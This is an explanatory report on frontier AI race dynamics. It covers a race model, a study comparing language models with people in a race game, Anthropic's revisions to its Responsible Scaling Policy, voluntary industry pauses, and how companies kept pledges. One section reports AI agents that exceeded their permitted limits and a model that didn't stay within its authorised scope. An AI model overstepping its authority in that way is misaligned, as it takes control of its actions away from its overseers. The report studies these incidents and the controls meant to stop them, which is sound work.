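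The experiment supports Fudenberg and Koh's claim that people respond to a rival's speed, perhaps more than to the danger. It doesn't test their cut-offs. The risk in the experiment fell only on the winner, so a reckless player couldn't ruin a careful one. The prize also made a tiny lead very valuable. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe move wins the whole prize and raises a player's expected total from 59 points to 99, even at the highest risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a tiny lead is worth almost nothing. For AI companies, the value of a tiny lead is probably somewhere in between, since a slightly better model may win many customers but seldom all of them.

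### The same race with language models

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compares 340 people from the original experiment with seven language models playing the same game, using 60 players per model. The table gives the share of Unsafe choices in the first five rounds for six of the language models. It also shows how heavily a statistical model relied on the opponent's last move, one of its five inputs, to predict a player's next choice.

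| Player | Unsafe choices | Weight of the opponent's last move |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% |
| People | 56% | 48% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | 15% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | 7% |

GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to that of people, but it barely responded to its opponent. Claude Sonnet 5 responded to its opponent about as much as people did but was far more cautious. The 43% figure for Claude Opus 5 is misleading. It played against the same model, and both chose Unsafe almost always at low risk and almost never at high risk, so the opponent's last move only reflected the level of risk.

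People also differed from one another much more than copies of a model did. When Pham and colleagues grouped similar sequences of play, they found people in all eleven groups, but every Claude Opus 5 player they grouped was in one of two. Telling a model to take more risks raised its share of Unsafe choices by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model, whereas people's own attitudes to risk made almost no difference to their choices.

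It isn't clear that the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues checked this in detail with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time. The seven models in the comparison may have done better. Even so, the results are a reason not to use simulated races to predict how people, let alone company boards, will act.

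### If developers misjudge the risk

Fudenberg and Koh assume that both developers know the hazard and the safe level, but in practice nobody can measure either precisely. If the true hazard is 0.05 but both developers believe it is 0.01, they race, expecting a value of 14.3, and get 9.1, with a 39% chance of disaster within ten years. If the true hazard is 0.01 but they believe it is 0.05, they pace and get 12.5 instead of 14.3. The developers lose 3.4 from the first mistake, compared with pacing, which is nearly twice the 1.8 they lose from the second. The difference is far greater for everyone else.

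Disagreement about the hazard is a problem even if one developer is right. If A believes the hazard is 0.07 and B believes it is 0.01, B races. A would slow down while it was in the lead, but once B overtakes it, A's restraint no longer reduces the danger. The developers' risks might also really differ. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another model of a two-player race, describes an extension in which players choose how much to invest in safety research, and a player that invests more faces a lower risk. Such a developer might conclude that it should lead, and its rival might think the same about itself.

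Developers can do more to coordinate their pace by agreeing on how to measure risk than by repeating that they would slow down if others did. A shared test could keep them to the same threshold even if it were inaccurate, as long as they all accepted its result, but it would need to be accurate to keep people safe.

### If there are more than two developers

The hazard depends only on the leading developer, so developers far behind can go at full speed without adding to it. Pacing requires every company at or near the front to hold back, because a single one that races restores the danger. If six such companies each had an independent 95% chance of holding back, all six would do so 74% of the time. With 16 companies, the figure would be 44%.

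In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh argue that one of their results extends to any number of developers. If all developers can see who has stopped, once the danger is high enough, each one that stops knows that the remaining ones will see it and stop in turn. This assumes that developers see each other stop instantly and that all of them are rational, and both assumptions become harder to believe as the group grows.

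Other work suggests that developers are more reckless in crowded markets. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports a finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that splitting an industry into more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. But when Pham and colleagues had groups of three, four and five copies of a model race each other, they found no steady trend with group size. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. These trials were small, and the payoffs also changed with group size, so they don't settle whether more competitors make a race riskier.

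### Does pacing protect incumbents?

Critics, including the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, have warned that government intervention could mainly protect established AI companies and their profits. Fudenberg and Koh mention this concern but don't model it. Their model has no customers and no companies waiting to enter the market.

The pacing strategy would not protect a leader, at least from its existing rival. The second-place developer goes at full speed until it catches up, so a leader that holds back gives up its advantage. The leader accepts this because it prefers sharing the market to risking a disaster.

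However, their assumption that α is greater than β rules out the case that critics fear. Under this assumption, progress by both developers raises both their profits, so they have no reason to slow down together unless there is some danger. If β were greater than α, each developer's progress would mostly take business from the other. Both would then earn more by slowing down together even if the technology were perfectly safe, and talk of safety could be a cover for an ordinary cartel.

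Outsiders can't easily observe α and β, but they can see whom an agreement slows down. A restriction on the most capable models reduces the danger and slows the leaders most. If a newcomer's models are far below the safe limit, requiring a licence it can't afford keeps out a competitor without reducing the danger.

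## How have developers' own thresholds held when keeping them was expensive?

The developers in Fudenberg and Koh's model make no promises and hold back only when doing so benefits them. Some real developers have promised in writing to hold back. Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI. In February 2026, Anthropic removed the policy's best-known promise. Less than nine months later, it announced that it had met one of the policy's main thresholds.

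### What Anthropic promised in 2023

The first version of the policy matched capability levels with sets of safeguards, which Anthropic called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). If its models were about to outpace its safeguards, Anthropic would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". The change log of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes the company's 2024 description of this as a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

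The promise had an exception from the start. As Williams and Freund explain, the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version widened the exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if any other developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then also have to make a serious effort to persuade the US government to act. Anthropic put this in a footnote, and many readers seem to have missed it.

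| Version | Date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Safety levels and the promise to pause |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Less frequent full testing; a wider exception for careless rivals |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | No more promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Promise to pause removed; four new elements added |
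| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | New definition of the AI research threshold; a statement that Anthropic may pause in other cases |
| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | More power for Anthropic's oversight trust over outside reviews |
| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | New definition of the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | AI research threshold harder to meet; fewer staff guaranteed unredacted risk reports |

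Anthropic had dropped smaller promises before 2026, giving a reason each time. It tested less often because a three-month cycle had forced its teams to run frequent tests instead of better ones. It stopped requiring ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders because, in its view, the few employees who could steal a model had little effect on the risk. That change took effect on May 14, 2025, eight days before Anthropic first put ASL-3 protections into use. But Anthropic also tightened its policy in version 2.1 by adding a threshold for models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme.

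### What version 3.0 put in place of the pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separated what the company would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic still promised unconditionally to keep its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological misuse, which include filters, access controls and security for model weights. Stronger measures became recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

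The row on automated AI research shows the difference. When AI could dramatically speed up AI research, every developer should be able to make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state couldn't steal or use the developer's models to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require RAND Security Level 4, a standard meant to stop state-level attackers from stealing model weights. Anthropic's own plan for the same threshold consists of steps that don't require it to stop: starting ambitious security projects, logging all critical development work and having AI search the logs for threats, testing its models' behaviour more systematically, and publishing what it finds.

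The second new element is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments". One goal was to get better at bypassing its own filters than all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws. Anthropic had only moderate confidence that it could do this by January 1, 2027. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it finished on October 6, 2026, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run since April. So a developer can finish such work on time even without a penalty for missing the goal, although here Anthropic both set the goal and judged the result.

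The third element is the risk report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. In it, Anthropic must assess the danger from its models, including some that it uses only internally, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. It must also admit when it considers the absolute risk significant, even if its marginal risk is small. Marginal risk is what a developer adds to the danger that other companies' models already pose. Citing only a small marginal risk could mislead readers. Ten developers could each add one percentage point to the yearly risk of a catastrophe and truthfully call their own share small, although together they would have added about ten points.

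If an argument about marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. The trust is an oversight body that can appoint four of Anthropic's seven directors (NPR, *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, 2026). The fourth element is an appendix of promises that depend on competitors.

### Promises that depend on rivals

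The appendix contains three conditional commitments. The first two apply to "highly capable" models, which in version 3.0 meant models that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

1. **Anthropic in the lead.** Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment until it does. The duty ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
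2. **Competitors have strong safety measures.** Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It must then reduce risk at least as much as they do, and will delay until it can.
3. **General upleveling.** A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar or lower cost. Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay anything.

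The duty to delay therefore depends on how close the rivals are and how careful they are:

| Anthropic has a highly capable model, and... | Must it delay if its safeguards fall short? |
|---|---|
| no rival is close | Yes, until it has a strong argument or loses its lead |
| rivals are close, and all of them have strong safety measures | Yes, until it matches them |
| rivals are close, and at least one has weak safety measures | No |
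| it can't tell which of these is true | It must use its best judgment |

The third row describes an ordinary race, in which several developers are close together and one is careless. That one developer releases Anthropic from any duty to delay, however careful the others are. This follows from Anthropic's reasoning, since a pause would leave the careless developer in front. But it also means the appendix constrains Anthropic least in what may be the most dangerous situation.

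The first clause also limits how long Anthropic would have to delay. If it were three months ahead, it would have to wait about three months at most, because by then a rival would have caught up. The leader in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy also lets its rival catch up, but both then continue at the safe speed. Under the appendix, Anthropic would have to keep holding back only if the second clause then applied.

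If two developers both adopted the second clause, both might have strong safeguards and have to match each other, or both might lack them and not have to delay. Which outcome they reached would depend on what each expected of the other, as in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model. Anthropic also requires strong evidence about its rivals' safety, but concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether a clause applies. Outsiders would find it even harder to show that a clause applied and Anthropic ignored it.

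OpenAI and Google DeepMind also left room for their commitments to depend on what rivals did. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if another developer released a dangerous model without comparable ones. It would first have to confirm the release rigorously and judge that lowering its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 was looser, stating only that the company's adoption of the measures might depend on whether others across the field adopted similar ones.

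OpenAI's clause resembles the exception in Anthropic's second version. Both companies started from high safeguards and could move down if a rival was careless. Anthropic now starts lower and moves up if its rivals are careful or far behind. The two designs could lead to the same safeguards if everyone had full information. When nobody is sure what the rivals are doing, a developer that starts high stays high, while one that starts low stays low. OpenAI's duty to announce any reduction also gives outsiders a definite event to look for. (Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules, so its clause may since have changed.)

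### Did Anthropic break its promise?

Anthropic's main reason for the change was that the danger depends on what all developers do. It argued that if one paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this hadn't happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

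Williams and Freund report two further arguments. The first is that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because under the old policy this would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. The second comes from Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0. He emphasised how much effort the ASL-3 protections had taken and claimed that the highest security standards weren't currently possible. If they weren't, a company that had promised to meet them could keep its promise only by stopping.

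The critics mainly object to what Anthropic had let people believe. In October 2023 Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, defended such policies in a post titled *RSPs are pauses done right*. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic gave the impression that its commitment to pause was binding, and failed to correct people who understood it that way. Some of those people now doubt that it will keep its new commitments either. Karnofsky himself said the biggest change in version 3.0 was the move away from implied unilateral commitments to pause.

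Williams and Freund also think the change makes it more likely that Anthropic will release models with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. A pause would have been a credible signal that the company considered the risks serious. If Anthropic instead reports that the danger is too high but defends the release anyway, it is unlikely to provoke the same reaction. They worry that companies that modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own, without adding comparable reports. In Pei's terms, the revision could become the new status quo from which others bargain.

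Even so, their view became more positive as they studied the new policy. They see three options that Anthropic had:

- It could keep the promise and actually pause, and so fall behind.
- It could keep the promise and use the exception when the time came, which would tempt it to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't.
- It could drop the promise openly, explain why and offer something else.

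Their preference for the last depends on their belief that Anthropic was unlikely to pause in any case. If they are right, the promise was never very credible, and outsiders lost little when Anthropic dropped it. But if there was a fair chance that Anthropic would have kept it, outsiders lost a real protection, and Anthropic's candour about dropping it doesn't make up for that.

Anthropic has since answered some of their other criticisms. They objected that the policy required independent review only under narrow conditions, and in version 3.2 Anthropic let the trust request a review at any time and approve the reviewers. They also argued that a company that blames a collective problem should push harder for regulation, and Anthropic's chief executive did so in the autumn. But they had suggested further unconditional promises, such as minimum spending on safety goals, and the change log for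 version 3.4 lists none.

Anthropic's policy had provided for regular updates since 2023, and Anthropic published this one with its reasons, so the revision that ended its promise to pause was permitted. Anthropic would have breached the policy only if it had trained or released a model without the safeguards then required, and the critics' case doesn't rest on that. But people who had relied on the promise, perhaps by taking a job at Anthropic or by arguing that regulation could wait, lost much the same as they would have after a breach.

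The case also shows that the simple account of revoking costs leaves out a developer's option to rewrite its promise before a model crosses the threshold. In the earlier example, once a model crosses, the promise would cost the developer 30 to keep and 12 to break. If the developer can also rewrite the promise beforehand, at a cost of 4 in lost trust, its choice depends on p, the chance that a model will soon cross.

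- If the developer waits and then breaks the promise, it expects to pay 12p. Rewriting is cheaper once p is above 33%.
- If breaking the promise costs 40 instead, the developer would keep it and expects to pay 30p. Rewriting is now cheaper once p is above 13%.

A harsher penalty for breaking a promise therefore makes the developer rewrite the promise sooner, unless the penalty also covers rewriting. Either way, the developer tends to abandon the promise as the threshold gets close.

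### The threshold arrives

Anthropic revised the definition of its AI research threshold twice after February. Version 3.0 had measured progress against the pace from 2018 to 2024. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), the threshold is met if the company's models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the rate of progress that Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. For the second condition, version 3.4 added that the rate must also be double the fastest that Anthropic had seen over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much.

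To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose progress without AI's help would now be 10 units a year, the fastest earlier stretch was 14 and the actual rate is 22. Anthropic would have met the threshold under version 3.1, which would be 20, but would still be well short of the 28 required under version 3.4.

Anthropic explained that it wanted to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that if AI's help only offset a slowdown from other causes, there would be no strong reason to expect progress to accelerate. The argument is reasonable, but adopting it made the threshold harder to reach just as the company was approaching it. Anthropic admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

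In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. The evaluator METR reviewed the unredacted text. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that METR concluded the public version understated the acceleration and calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't.

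METR published a broader investigation in November, after 11 weeks of work inside Anthropic. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR's best guess was that Anthropic's use of its own AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from the report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but wasn't involved in the investigation and hadn't seen the unredacted report.

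On November 10, Anthropic stated in an amended prospectus for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't meet the threshold on its own. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

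This somewhat supports the argument that the old policy discouraged honesty. Once crossing the threshold could no longer trigger a pause, Anthropic declared the crossing based on forecasts, without waiting for conclusive data. But the declaration came in a document for investors, who can sue a company that hides a material risk, so the new policy may not be the reason for it.

The declaration would have required much more of Anthropic under its old policy. According to Williams and Freund, the threshold in version 3.0 is the one Anthropic had earlier used to measure the higher of its two levels for AI research. At that level, the company would have had to have stronger safeguards in place, pause, or invoke its exception. Under version 3.4, it has to carry out its security and monitoring plans and report on them.

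Only the appendix could now require a delay. In the November filing, Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold, which left open whether either of the first two clauses applied. Its closest rivals have models of similar strength, so it would struggle to find clear evidence that none of them will soon catch up, and strong evidence that all of them are safe would be at least as hard to find. Anthropic is therefore probably in the third row of the table, where it has no duty to delay.

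Version 3.4 was still the latest when Cotra wrote on November 6. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish had just promised a report on how the company viewed its progress and its standing against its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Shortly before the listing, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of the policy. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary, does not indicate that this involved a pause.

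Outsiders can check only a little of this. McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic had redacted a lot of METR's report and that this made METR's work harder to verify, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster. Rodriguez notes that the redactions covered most of the evidence METR had found most convincing. Anthropic's staff can also act as a check by objecting if the public version of a risk report is misleading. Version 3.4 guarantees the fully unredacted report to at least 200 of them, whereas earlier versions promised it to everyone with regular clearance. NPR puts the workforce at 5,300, so that minimum of 200 is less than 4% of staff, although the others with clearance still receive a lightly redacted version.

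### Pauses that no threshold required

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both held back work after their AI agents exceeded their permitted limits in tests or training. These decisions required an immediate sacrifice from the companies, unlike the revisions to Anthropic's policy.

OpenAI announced on August 18 that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) meant to prepare its latest models for release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), its largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until August 28. In late September, after another incident, OpenAI paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

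Soon afterwards, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), an August 31 post by Anthropic, reports that the company responded similarly to its own incidents, stopping outside cybersecurity evaluations and pausing for several weeks its higher-risk training environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks.

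| Step | Did a written rule require it? | Duration | Main cost | What outsiders could see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | Possibly the rule for "Critical" models | Two weeks; until August 28 for the largest run | Lost training time | The company's account |
| OpenAI's September pause | No clear rule | Open-ended when announced | Lost training, testing and internal use | The company's account |
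| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | No clear rule | A successor reportedly came out in mid-November | A planned flagship release | That no release took place, but not the test results |
| Anthropic's paused environments | No; its policy only permits such a step | Several weeks | Lost training time and outside test results | The company's account |

The August pause is the hardest to classify. By August 7, OpenAI had said it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached "Critical" in cybersecurity, the level at which its rules required it to halt development. It formally classified the model as Critical on September 1, four days after restarting its largest training run. The rule may have influenced the pause, but the dates don't show that it was the cause.

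The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra fits the framework even less well. Capability thresholds concern what a model is able to do, but OpenAI was reportedly worried about what this model tended to do when it had a task. A model could stay below every capability threshold and still exceed its authority.

Since April, the appendix to Anthropic's policy has stated that the company would "strongly consider pausing" even when none of the three clauses applies. That sentence covered Anthropic's own case but didn't require a pause, so the company could have kept training without violating the policy.

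Developers mostly lost time, which becomes more valuable as progress speeds up. For a developer that improves its models twice as fast as a year ago, a two-week pause gives up as much progress as a four-week pause would have then. The delay to OpenAI's product seems to have been short. On November 17, Techkoll reported in a headline that OpenAI had launched GPT-6.2 Astra. If that is right, customers got a new flagship between about two and a half and seven weeks later than planned, depending on which day in October OpenAI had planned for. The launch would also suggest that the September pause had ended, at least in part.

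These cases are evidence that developers will sometimes give something up for safety. They are weaker evidence of altruism, because the companies had selfish reasons too. Customers don't want an agent that ignores its instructions, and a developer whose agents break into other people's systems may face lawsuits and regulators. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, the danger to the companies' own profits had risen enough to make slowing down worthwhile. A voluntary pause, like any instalment cost, doesn't oblige a company to pause again.

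### Slowing down together

Since the revision, Anthropic has said publicly that it would accept a pause if others joined. In June 2026, it supported one on condition that several well-resourced companies near the frontier, in more than one country, agreed to "stop under the same conditions", as Fortune (2026) reported. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI instead argued that week that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group" and that democratic governments should set the rules. Both positions allow a company to continue developing AI until others act.

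In September, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Dario Amodei responded with his call for a slowdown, as Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) recounts. His essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, set out three steps:

1. Companies would give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees.
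2. Democratic governments and the industry would work together to govern the pace of AI.
3. The United States would seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first, which it could take alone. The other two depend on governments and rivals, so the essay divides the work much as version 3.0 of the policy does.

In November, Amodei (2026) added a proposal for legislation, suggesting five principles in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Developers would have to assess their risks, submit to tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. Speed limits would rule out full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without people driving each step. The last principle is to pace the frontier itself. Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might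 get there first, AI has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

That last promise is broader than anything in the current policy, since it doesn't depend on competitors, but it is hard to test. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi objected that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes Anthropic can build AI safely, or why he thinks the company would notice if it couldn't and then stop. He also wanted Amodei to state whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if all the relevant parties took part. Without an answer, outsiders can't tell whether Amodei objects only to pausing alone, which an agreement with rivals would resolve, or to pausing at all.

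Amodei made a similar promise when Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19. He said the company would pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". In an interview the same day, he compared Anthropic to a driver who used to drive at 60 miles an hour, could now drive at 200 and chooses 90. METR's estimate of a doubled pace would be 120 miles an hour on that scale, but he didn't offer the comparison as a measurement, and METR's data predate the listing.

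His critics saw little restraint. The day before the listing, the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement condemning Anthropic's pursuit of self-improving AI. Techkoll reports that a co-founder of xAI, a rival developer, signed the statement. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, claimed that Anthropic warns the public about uncontrollable systems while telling potential investors that self-improvement is its competitive advantage. The claim about investors is Tegmark's account of private conversations.

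The listing also changes who bears the cost of a delay. Legal experts told NPR that commercial pressure could affect decisions that might hurt the share price, such as holding back a risky model. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against a social mission, which the trust is meant to protect. But the seven founders can dissolve the trust if they all agree and a majority of the voting shareholders supports them. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School pointed out that founders and employees could side against the trust and neutralise its control in a dispute over whether to spend a few more months on safety tests. The founders each hold shares worth more than $20 billion, so such a delay could cost them a lot of money.

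## Do companies do what they promise governments?

Anthropic could rewrite its own safety policy without asking anyone, but when a company makes a promise to a government, the government could notice a failure and object. Companies made such promises to the White House in 2023 and 2026 and at the Seoul summit in 2024. Researchers have checked every company that signed the 2023 pledge.

### Scoring the 2023 pledge

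Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on the pledge they had signed. Seven signed in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. The researchers used the pledge's wording to divide its eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company restricts access to its model weights to the staff who need it. They looked for evidence only in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator. They agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team settled the rest.

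The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best, with 25 of the 30 indicators (83%), and Apple did worst, with four (13%). Scores also varied widely between commitments:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watermarks and other ways to identify AI-made content | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information with companies and governments | 53% |
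| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Using AI for society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% |

The 17% comes from the study's abstract, while its results section gives 23%. The figures differ because Palantir's score for protecting model weights is zero in the text but full marks in the table. Either figure is the lowest for any commitment. Wang and colleagues point out that the commitment made little sense for some signatories because they largely don't develop models.

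The watermarking score is misleadingly high because eight of the companies made no models that produce audio or images, so they got full marks without doing anything. Leaving out their watermarking points lowers the overall average from 53% to 50%.

The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%. Six of the seven early signatories belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, and they averaged 74%. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%. The gap is therefore mostly between the leading developers and everyone else, and signing early may have had little to do with it. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence before the scoring. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices fitted the pledge better.

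### Silence, breach and cause

A company scored zero on an indicator if the researchers found no relevant documents or only unconvincing ones. But companies had promised to publish evidence for only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting. A company could keep its weights in a secure facility, watch for insider threats and still score zero because it published nothing about these measures. It might have a good reason not to, since a detailed description of its defences could help a thief. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three points for protecting weights, so companies can evidently disclose something about their security.

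When a pledge is to report publicly, a company's failure to publish is better evidence of a breach. All 16 companies described what their models could do, but only five published safety evaluations: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Whether a missing report breaches the pledge is still arguable, because the July version covered only models more powerful than the industry's current frontier. A company whose new models trailed the leader's could claim that it owed no report. The September version instead covered any model more powerful than the company's own best one.

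High scores can also mislead, because the researchers gave credit for a helpful step even if the company also undermined it. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child protection groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting sexual exploitation there.

Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the pledge had changed a company's behaviour, because the study has no scores from before July 2023 and none for companies that never signed. Developers also have commercial reasons to publicise what their models can do, even without a pledge. A stronger test would score the same indicators before and after the pledge, for signatories and for companies such as xAI and Mistral AI that hadn't signed. If, for example, signatories had risen from 30% to 53% while the others rose from 30% to 45%, the pledge could account for about 8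 of the signatories' 23 percentage points, assuming the two groups would otherwise have improved equally.

The government set up no system to monitor whether companies kept their promises. A signatory that neglected the security of its model weights therefore risked little, because breaking a promise has consequences only if somebody notices. Some companies assessed themselves generously. Salesforce, for example, cited its bug bounty as evidence that it rewarded outsiders for finding flaws, but didn't state that the programme covered its AI systems.

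Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges define what counts as completion, fit each company's role and require public evidence, such as a report after six months.

### What Seoul required

The Seoul commitments were more specific about when a company had to stop. Each signatory promised to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable, to explain how it would stay below that level, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risk it couldn't reduce enough.

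But each company chose its own thresholds. Suppose two developers have equally dangerous models, each with a 2% chance of contributing to a catastrophe. One set its limit at 1% and must stop, while the other set its limit at 5% and may release its model. Both would be keeping their promises. In practice, developers seldom give a number, which makes a breach harder to prove.

The Seoul commitments also included companies from more countries. Of the 16 original signatories that Wang and colleagues list, nine had signed the 2023 pledge, including all seven of its first signatories. The newcomers were xAI, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung, Zhipu, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute.

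Signatories had until the Paris summit of February 2025 to publish a safety framework, so outsiders could check whether each had done so on time. A year after the deadline, Williams and Freund counted only twelve companies with such a framework in their assessment for GovAI. Even if all twelve were among the 16 original signatories, at least four signatories had published nothing that Williams and Freund recognised as a framework.

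Publishing a framework was also the easiest part of the promise. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote in a foreword to the report by Bengio and colleagues that global risk management frameworks are still immature, with few quantitative benchmarks and significant gaps in the evidence. Companies can also revise a framework after publishing it. Anthropic's current policy lets it continue development when a close rival is careless, which is hard to reconcile with a promise not to develop a model whose risk is intolerable. Anthropic could reply that the Seoul text allows companies to change their approach if they explain why, and that Anthropic did explain its change.

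### The text of the White House accord

The accord that six companies signed on September 29, 2026, is one page long. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and must prevent models from accessing other systems in unintended ways.
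2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The text contains both opinions about what companies should do and promises about what the signatories will do. It opens with the belief that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". According to an analysis in the National Law Review, the next part describes the controls every frontier developer should have. The firmest wording comes near the end, where the signatories write that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not a law requires it.

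This difference affects whether anyone can check the promise. A company without an auditor can sincerely believe that every developer should have one. If it promises to have one by December 31, outsiders can tell on January 1 whether it kept its word. The September text gave no dates, so nobody could have shown that a company was late.

According to the National Law Review, the accord also doesn't set out who qualifies as an auditor, how the auditor should test the controls or whether anyone must publish the results. It names no agency to supervise the companies and sets no penalties.

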